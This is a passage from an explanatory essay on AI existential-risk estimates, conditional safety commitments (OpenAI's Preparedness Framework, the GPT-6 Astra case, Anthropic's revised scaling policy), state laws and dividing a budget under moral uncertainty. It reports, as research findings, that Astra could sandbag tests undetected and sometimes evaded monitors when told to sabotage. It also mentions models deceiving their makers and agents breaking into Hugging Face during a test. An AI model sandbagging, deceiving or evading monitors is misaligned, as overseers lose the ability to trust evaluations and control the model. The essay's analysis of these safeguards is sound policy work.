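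This overstates the difficulty, because only a tiny part of the imagined test consists of forecasts that reveal the fault. Suppose the same cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If 1% were right, about ten would happen, but probably none will, and the exaggeration will be obvious. We can test how well people judge rare events in general, but not whether that skill carries over to AI. The argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of similar cases.

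Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases may lower the estimates, but they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. They conclude that instead of restricting AI development, governments should adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

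In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replies that words such as "negligible" also express estimates, only less clearly. If a policy suits a range of estimates, we need to know what the range is. The essay gives the example of someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand.

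The example is meant to show how people learn from events, but it also shows how stating probabilities as numbers can help people notice a contradiction. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe by this route. That is already ten times the person's estimate of the total risk. Someone who had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" might not have noticed the contradiction.

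The essay also cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is evidence that forecasters can predict wars, but wars have many precedents, so it doesn't answer the objection about AI.

Several readers of *AI as Normal Technology* pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase the risk. A policy should do acceptably even if the risk is high. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them low priority.

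To show how the risk could be small, one sceptical reader multiplied five probabilities, from the arrival of human-level AI to the failure of friendly AI systems to stop a hostile one, and got about 1%. The reader then lowered the figure, perhaps to 1 in 10,000, because the argument resembles the thinking of doomsday cults and detailed long-term predictions have a bad record. If the $10 billion programme removes 1% of the risk, it easily passes a cost-benefit test when the risk is 1% but fails when the risk is 1 in 10,000. The decision therefore depends on an adjustment with no calculation behind it, the kind of thing Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

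Their objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions, as they intend. Funding research burdens people much less, and governments routinely fund it without knowing the odds of success. But the objection also counts against the break-even test if we cannot give even a rough reason to think the risk is above 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which suggests that they would accept a figure around 0.015%. That is half the break-even risk in the example, so a techno-optimist who holds that estimate should support the programme only if it removes at least 2% of the risk.

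The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents its account of AI's future as the median outcome and avoids giving probabilities of its own. Someone can agree that AI will probably turn out this way and still want protection in case it doesn't, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### What an estimate of 25% can mean

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hardly anyone outside would accept a 10% chance of a plane crash. The same number can therefore express either a measured risk or uncertainty about what the risk is.

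Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants to distinguish the two. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- Judging by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.
- You know of only one star on the six sides, so the evidence gives you a Belief of 1/6.
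- Four sides could have stars, since you have ruled out only two, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

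An estimate of 25% can then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who claims to know everything relevant and to have strong evidence that a catastrophe will not happen. It can also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from an expert who knows almost nothing but has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. The Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The first estimate gives us reason to fund prevention, while the second gives us more reason to fund tests and research from which we might learn what we face.

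The sceptics and the concerned group might have the same Belief and disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. For example, an assessment of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but interviews with the two groups suggest that their Beliefs do differ. The concerned group gave weight to precedents in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly.

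Lohn's formula for probability makes the strong assumption that the possibilities we know nothing about resemble those we have evidence on. When ignorance is 0.996, a probability of 25% comes entirely from the ratio between two very small amounts of evidence. Someone who thinks that most predicted disasters never happen should give a much lower figure. We should therefore be reluctant to use such a 25% in a cost-benefit calculation. A high Plausibility isn't a good reason to spend money either, because Plausibility rises with ignorance.

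Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are simply ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, because both have evidence for a catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, one common rule gives a combined Belief of 0.042. The same two figures can lead to results that differ by a factor of nearly eight, depending on what the experts meant. Lohn admits that different rules can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable.

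He proposes only that policymakers keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Even a funder who counts only Belief could support the programme in the example. In the assessments that give both groups the same Belief, that Belief is 0.05%. If the money removes 1% of the risk, this is above the 0.03% needed if everyone would die, but below the 0.3% needed if only a tenth would.

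### Why experts disagree

More discussion might bring experts closer together, but it would leave much of the uncertainty in place. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which could remain even if they all agreed.

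*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

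Field found that 63% of participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. Those who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave participants short articles, including some that argued for the danger, their opinions hardly changed.

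The survey is better evidence that people can agree on what to do without agreeing about the danger. In it, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, being concerned doesn't require giving anything up, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, so those who care about AI risk may be overrepresented.

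Agreement on a probability may tell us little if the answers draw on the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers who had answered the same question. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, probably including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments. The answers add little to the evidence we already had from people.

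### Agreeing on a threshold

A doctoral researcher writing in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter proposes that a risk analysis start by working out which values of p(doom) would change what we do, since we care about the figure because a higher one would justify larger sacrifices. In the researcher's example, the decision is the same whether the risk is 1% or 25%, provided that the money spent removes 1% of it. Disagreement about the risk therefore matters only when people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting.

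The more spending we ask for, the more likely disaster has to be to justify it. On the corrected version of Jones's calculation, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If that spending removed a tenth of the danger, the probability of extinction would have to be at least 0.85% to justify it. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, the probability would have to be at least 8.5%, which is higher than the median expert's forecast for 2050 even with rapid progress.

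For a donor, AI work matches the best health charities only if $10 billion lowers the probability of disaster by at least about 1 in 2,300. If the money removes 1% of the risk, that probability must be above 4%. Many people who could agree to the government programme would disagree about whether AI work meets this standard, and so would many who agree on the probability of disaster but not on how much of the risk the money would remove.

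For a long delay, the threshold depends on what people would lose by waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters think life expectancy could rise by ten years if progress is rapid. Bostrom uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years in his formula. If we use ten extra years instead, and safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, people now alive do best to wait until the risk of extinction has fallen to about 4%, compared with 19% in his version. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore disagree about whether to wait if one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects only better medicine.

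The case for funding some work needs much less agreement. Its supporters have to agree that the work would lower the probability of disaster by more than about 3 in a million if the disaster would kill everyone, or 3 in 100,000 if it would kill a tenth of people. They can disagree about how far the reduction exceeds that threshold. Someone who thinks we cannot tell whether it exceeds the threshold at all would need a way to decide without probabilities.

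## Commitments that apply only if a danger appears

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree in advance on what to do if it appears. A landlord who is sure her roof is sound can sign a lease that requires her to repair any leaks, because she doesn't expect any. Several AI companies have made similar promises to have certain protections in place once a model can do certain things.

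Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example in which the condition, or "tripwire", is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, since anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as it approached the tripwire.

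### Why people with opposed forecasts can sign

Karnofsky presents such a rule as a compromise between people who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who expect it much later or never. The first group expects the rule to bring important protections before long, while the second expects it to require little more than tests.

Suppose that testing costs $50 million, and that if a model reached the tripwire, the protections would cost another $5 billion and prevent $20 billion of expected harm. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance of reaching the tripwire expects to pay $50 million + 0.01 × $5 billion = $100 million, and to prevent 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million of harm. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects to pay about $4.6 billion and prevent $18 billion of harm, so both of them should sign the commitment.

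If p is the chance of reaching the tripwire, B the harm prevented in that case, C the cost of the protections and T the cost of testing, the rule is worthwhile when

p × (B − C) > T.

With these invented figures, p has to exceed about 0.3%. The conditional argument therefore does need a premise about probability, but a very weak one.

It also needs B to be larger than C, meaning the protections' benefits would outweigh their drawbacks if the danger were real. Karnofsky's primer assumes this for the sake of the example. People can reject this assumption regardless of what they think machines will be able to do. Someone who wants AI models to be available for anyone to download may think that locking up the weights does more harm than good. Someone who thinks no protection would work against a very capable system may want a ban instead.

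### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases existing dangers of this size, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High or Critical, and also during development if the model is rated Critical.

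A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from that time, criticized OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical abilities. The post also said that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally left open how sure the company had to be that its safeguards would work.

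OpenAI had to work out its response sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

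OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The precautions required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

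OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Since some requests still got through, OpenAI also relied on automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It released Astra two days later but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

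The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company tightened its controls when it could not rule out the danger, without having to settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. It is harder to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework, because OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, Astra's test results and the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

OpenAI also did not stop all work on Astra, because some training already met the new controls. This is compatible with the promise, because the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

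### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, it dropped that pledge in version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

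Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models able to double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

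The condition now depends partly on other companies. If Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, neither promise applies, however dangerous the models are. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The old pledge had an exception, so the change is smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the exception to a footnote that at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The old policy started from strong protections that Anthropic could relax, while the new one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will strengthen if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

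OpenAI's own exception allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but it makes no such promise about the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

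### What state laws count as a catastrophe

A law can bind competitors at the same time. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it noted that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice had begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

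The table compares the definition in California's SB 53 with the one in New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50, in a single incident | 100 or more |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion, in a single incident | At least $1 billion |
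| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Creation or use of such a weapon |
| Acts by the model itself | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control | Conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it |

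These thresholds are far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and declines to adopt California's definition. The term can therefore refer to a disaster with 51 victims or to the end of humanity, depending on the document.

A legislator could vote for either definition while thinking that machines will never be conscious, that extinction from AI is impossible and that people in the distant future do not matter. Both definitions address Searle's worry about real motives by classifying the act as if a human had done it. This solution is incomplete because murder requires a state of mind, and a court might have to decide what corresponds to intent in a machine. Something like Häggström's z-desires would be enough for that.

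The laws presuppose that an AI model could materially contribute to a disaster of this size, and that developers can learn something useful by looking for the danger. SB 53 also covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", so probability matters, but the law sets no numerical threshold. People who put the chance of extinction at one in a million can easily accept all of this. The 2026 expert panel thought a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was more likely than not by 2050.

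SB 53 is only partly conditional. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. These developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they choose most of the thresholds and protections. A sceptic therefore has to accept some paperwork now, while the expensive protections still depend on conditions the companies write.

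### Dangers that appear before the tests detect them

A rule of this kind fails if the harm comes before anyone knows that its condition has been met. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test of their hacking ability, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But its framework requires safeguards against severe harm throughout development only at the Critical level, so a serious danger arose at a stage that the rules covered less strictly.

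A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and that it sometimes got past the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this unprompted. But they make a low test score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

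Defenders of these commitments reply that developers can leave a margin for error. The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would be to give novices an AI model and basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use harmless substitutes or ask the model questions about biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to help a novice much. If a model does well, the developer can add protections before anyone proves that it is dangerous.

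Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, but that doesn't show the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

This caution makes the bargain worse for sceptics. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example still gives the real danger a 1% chance but thinks there is a 50% chance that a model will pass the easy tests and trigger the protections. The expected cost is then $50 million + 0.5 × $5 billion, or about $2.6 billion, to prevent the same $200 million of harm, so the sceptic should refuse to sign. A cautious rule can win support from people with opposed forecasts only if false alarms are rare or the protections are cheap.

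### Promises that companies can rewrite

Conditional commitments are easy to agree on because people can sign them expecting never to have to keep them. Those people then have a strong reason to withdraw if the condition is met. Anthropic dropped its pledge as its leaders were coming to expect a reasonable chance of reaching much more demanding thresholds within two years. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

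*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if-then commitments written in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, without a general pause. The post calls for companies to act as though they had made those commitments.

But some early conditions were badly chosen. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. It later decided that the level of ability it had in mind did not call for them, and made that ability a signal for further testing instead. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it wanted to save money. The change is easier to trust if the company makes it well before any model nears the threshold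 and publishes its reasons.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends Anthropic's revision, which he led. He says these policies were meant to make companies work harder on precautions, by making it embarrassing to fall short of a published standard, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He credits the old policy with Anthropic's progress against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to break its rules. That progress required many departments to cooperate.

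He also argues that rigid promises can backfire. If a company must stop when a model passes a threshold, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't passed it. Williams and Freund accept this point. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

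Karnofsky's defence is convincing on precautions, but he also concedes that a single company's conditional promise gives us little reason to expect a long delay. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy. A law that set the conditions itself would be harder to escape. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not prevent the change.

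### Paying before the condition is met

The earlier calculation assumed that developers could put the protections in place when they needed them, but many take years to build. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models from a major state's hackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

Suppose $2 billion of the $5 billion must be spent in advance. The sceptic now pays $2.05 billion, including the tests, whether or not the danger appears. If it does appear, the remaining protections cost $3 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm, a net gain of $17 billion. The rule is worthwhile only if the chance of reaching the tripwire is above 2.05/17, or about 12%, compared with 0.3% before. Two people who put that chance at 1% and 90% could both accept the original rule, but only the second should accept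 this one.

The Carnegie Endowment primer treats planning as an advantage of these commitments, since a company that expects a dangerous ability in a certain number of years can work out when to hire people and build defences. This doesn't help when a company and a regulator disagree about when the ability will arrive.

One answer is to make the preparation conditional too. OpenAI does this with the High level of self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is as useful to each researcher as a capable engineering assistant. By then, the company expects to have made significant progress on the defences it will need at Critical. A sceptic can accept a series of such steps, because each is required only after new evidence. But there has to be enough time between steps to do the work. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026, and by August it could no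 longer rule out Critical. Six months was enough to improve monitoring and isolate test systems, but it would not be enough for defences that take years.

Developers could also skip the early spending on safety work and agree that, if the danger appears, they will stop development for as long as that work takes. Sceptics should prefer this, since they expect never to have to stop. People who expect the danger soon would have to rely on companies to keep the promise when a pause would cost those companies most, so they have good reason to want some of the money spent now.

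## Dividing a budget among rival moral outlooks

A foundation choosing between bednets and AI safety research has to spend its money without knowing how much people in the far future matter, and no test of an AI model can show that. It can divide its budget among the moral outlooks it finds plausible. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has done this for about a decade under the name "worldview diversification". Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

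### Why Coefficient Giving divides its money

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about morality, facts, or how to reason when facts are scarce.

Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, used hens to show how much such beliefs matter. GiveWell estimated that about $100 spent on bednets prevented the loss of one year of human life. Campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values hens as much as humans should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should think the campaigns do no good.

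Karnofsky argued for dividing the money because returns diminish. He guessed that in fields such as AI safety, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. With stakes like these, a donor might still do best to put all her money on her best guess, and Karnofsky accepted that philanthropists can take that risk, since funding a charity that achieves nothing doesn't bankrupt them.

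Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5X if spent on the best one and X if spent on any other. Dividing the budget equally achieves 5X + 9X = 14X, while spending it all on the best achieves only 10X because of diminishing returns. On the same assumptions, spending it all on the best worldview is better if that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky conceded that diminishing returns probably can't justify diversification if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. By Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, AI work is 4,000 times as good as bednets, so a donor who trusts that figure needs another reason to keep funding bednets.

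Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness. People with different values might agree, before knowing who would become rich, that anyone who did would support the others' causes too. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings. If returns diminish as Karnofsky guessed, a rich donor who gave her own cause a tenth of her money would still achieve half as much for it as if she gave it everything. But no one made this agreement, and a donor who is sure of her values may doubt that she would have agreed to it. Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for people who are highly confident in one cause, or for anyone giving $100,000 a year or less.

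In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half its money to work chosen for its effects on the long-term future, and about 10% to "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations. It noted that the benefits to people alive today could also justify a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk. The organization is now called Coefficient Giving, and its current *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, scientific and technological progress, concern for animals, and global catastrophic risk. The last includes events that could cause extraordinary harm without permanently limiting humanity's potential, so funding AI work no longer requires a longtermist justification.

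### Removing one outlook

To see how much a budget depends on a contested premise, suppose a foundation is unsure which of three outlooks is right. The table shows its confidence in each outlook and how much good a unit of money does according to each.

| Outlook | Weight | Unit spent on AI risk | Unit spent on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the far future counts | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| B: only existing people count | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
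| C: only measured effects count | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted average score is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 201.5 for AI work and 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 for health. If the foundation maximises this average, it gives AI work the whole budget.

Without A, the other weights are rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375 so they add up to one. AI work then scores 0.625 × 3 = 1.875 and health scores 2, so health gets the whole budget. The original decision depended entirely on an outlook the foundation thought was probably wrong. Even a weight of about 1 in 8,000 for A would have given AI work the whole budget.

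The foundation could instead divide its money in proportion to the weights and spend each share on whatever is best on that outlook. AI work is best on both A and B, so it gets 70%. Without A it gets 62.5%, so most of the funding doesn't depend on the premise that the far future counts.

It does need the estimate under B that AI work is slightly better than health work for people now alive. If the research is half as effective as the foundation thought, its value under B falls from 3 to 1.5, and B's share goes to health. AI work then gets only 20% of the budget, or nothing if A is removed as well. The weighted average with all three outlooks would still give AI work the whole budget. Proportional shares make the budget depend less on longtermism but more on tractability, which is also disputed.

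### Rules for moral uncertainty

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* compares several rules for someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. One rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to choose the act with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the person's confidence in each. An act's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the moral reasons for it. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this rule in a 2020 book.

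Averaging the theories' values, weighted by your confidence in each theory, works well when a compromise is available. Suppose you are 51% confident in a theory on which three acts are worth 10, 9 and −10, and 49% confident in another on which they are worth −10, 9 and 10. The weighted averages are 0.2, 9 and −0.2, so you should choose the second act, which is nearly the best on both theories. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, you would follow the theory you find most likely, so you would choose the first act and take a 49% chance of doing something terrible.

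My Favourite Theory also has trouble with large numbers of theories. If 98 theories with a 1% chance each of being true recommend one act, and a single theory with a 2% chance recommends another, the rule picks the act recommended by the single theory. A rule called My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the act most likely to be best, but it still picks the first of the three acts in the earlier example.

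None of these rules normally divides a budget. Lloyd imagines a banker who is 60% confident in a moral theory on which she should give to global health and 40% confident in one on which she should help future generations. If each cause is five times as valuable as the other according to the theory that favours it, she maximises the average by giving everything to health. Lloyd finds it more plausible that she should split her donations 60 to 40. He proposes treating each theory as the owner of a share of her resources, in proportion to her confidence in it, and letting the owners trade.

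A moral parliament imagines delegates for each theory, with seats in proportion to your confidence, who vote or bargain over what to do. One way to model the bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. It maximises the product of the delegates' gains from a deal, each raised to the power of its weight. If *a* is the share spent on AI work, and failing to agree leaves all the delegates with their worst outcomes, the foundation should maximise

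a^0.2 × a^0.5 × (1 − a)^0.3 = a^0.7 × (1 − a)^0.3.

The answer is *a* = 70%, the same as with proportional shares. But this result depends on what would happen if the delegates reached no deal, and there is no fact about that, because the delegates are imaginary. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who applied Nash's method to moral uncertainty, tentatively prefer the weighted average.

The table shows the share of the budget that goes to AI work under each rule.

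| Rule | All three outlooks | Without A | All three, but AI work half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted average | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| My Favourite Option | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional shares or Nash bargaining | 70% | 62.5% | 20% |

### Comparing values across outlooks

The weighted average assumes that a unit of value on one outlook is worth the same as a unit on another. Open Philanthropy used hens to show that the choice of unit alone can change the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hen counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 hens is better than helping 1,000 people. If we measure in hens instead, a human is worth 100 hens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so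 the average overwhelmingly favours humans.

One possible solution is to rescale each outlook so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. In the foundation's case, AI work then beats health by 0.7 to 0.3 with A and by 0.625 to 0.375 without it, so removing longtermism no longer changes the decision. The drawback is that B's mild preference for AI work, 3 to 2, now counts as much as A's preference of 1,000 to 1.

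Coefficient Giving thinks the most compelling reason to diversify is that worldviews share no common scale, though it admits that this is controversial in philosophy. It generally divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this will not maximise its impact by any single standard. It can then avoid comparing a hen's welfare with a human's, but it must still judge how credible each worldview is.

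### What Rethink Priorities' parliament found

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built an online moral parliament so that donors could compare these rules. Its outlooks differ on questions such as whose welfare counts, whether future people matter, and how much risk to take. The delegates divide money among up to 19 invented projects.

In one test, the researchers modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism and 12% with other views that judge acts by their consequences. The researchers gave two-thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

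The results varied greatly with the rule. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured work on catastrophic risk. The weighted average divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp. Approval voting, which rewards projects that many delegates find acceptable, spread the money more widely. Nash bargaining and a rule that lets each outlook spend its own share spread it most widely.

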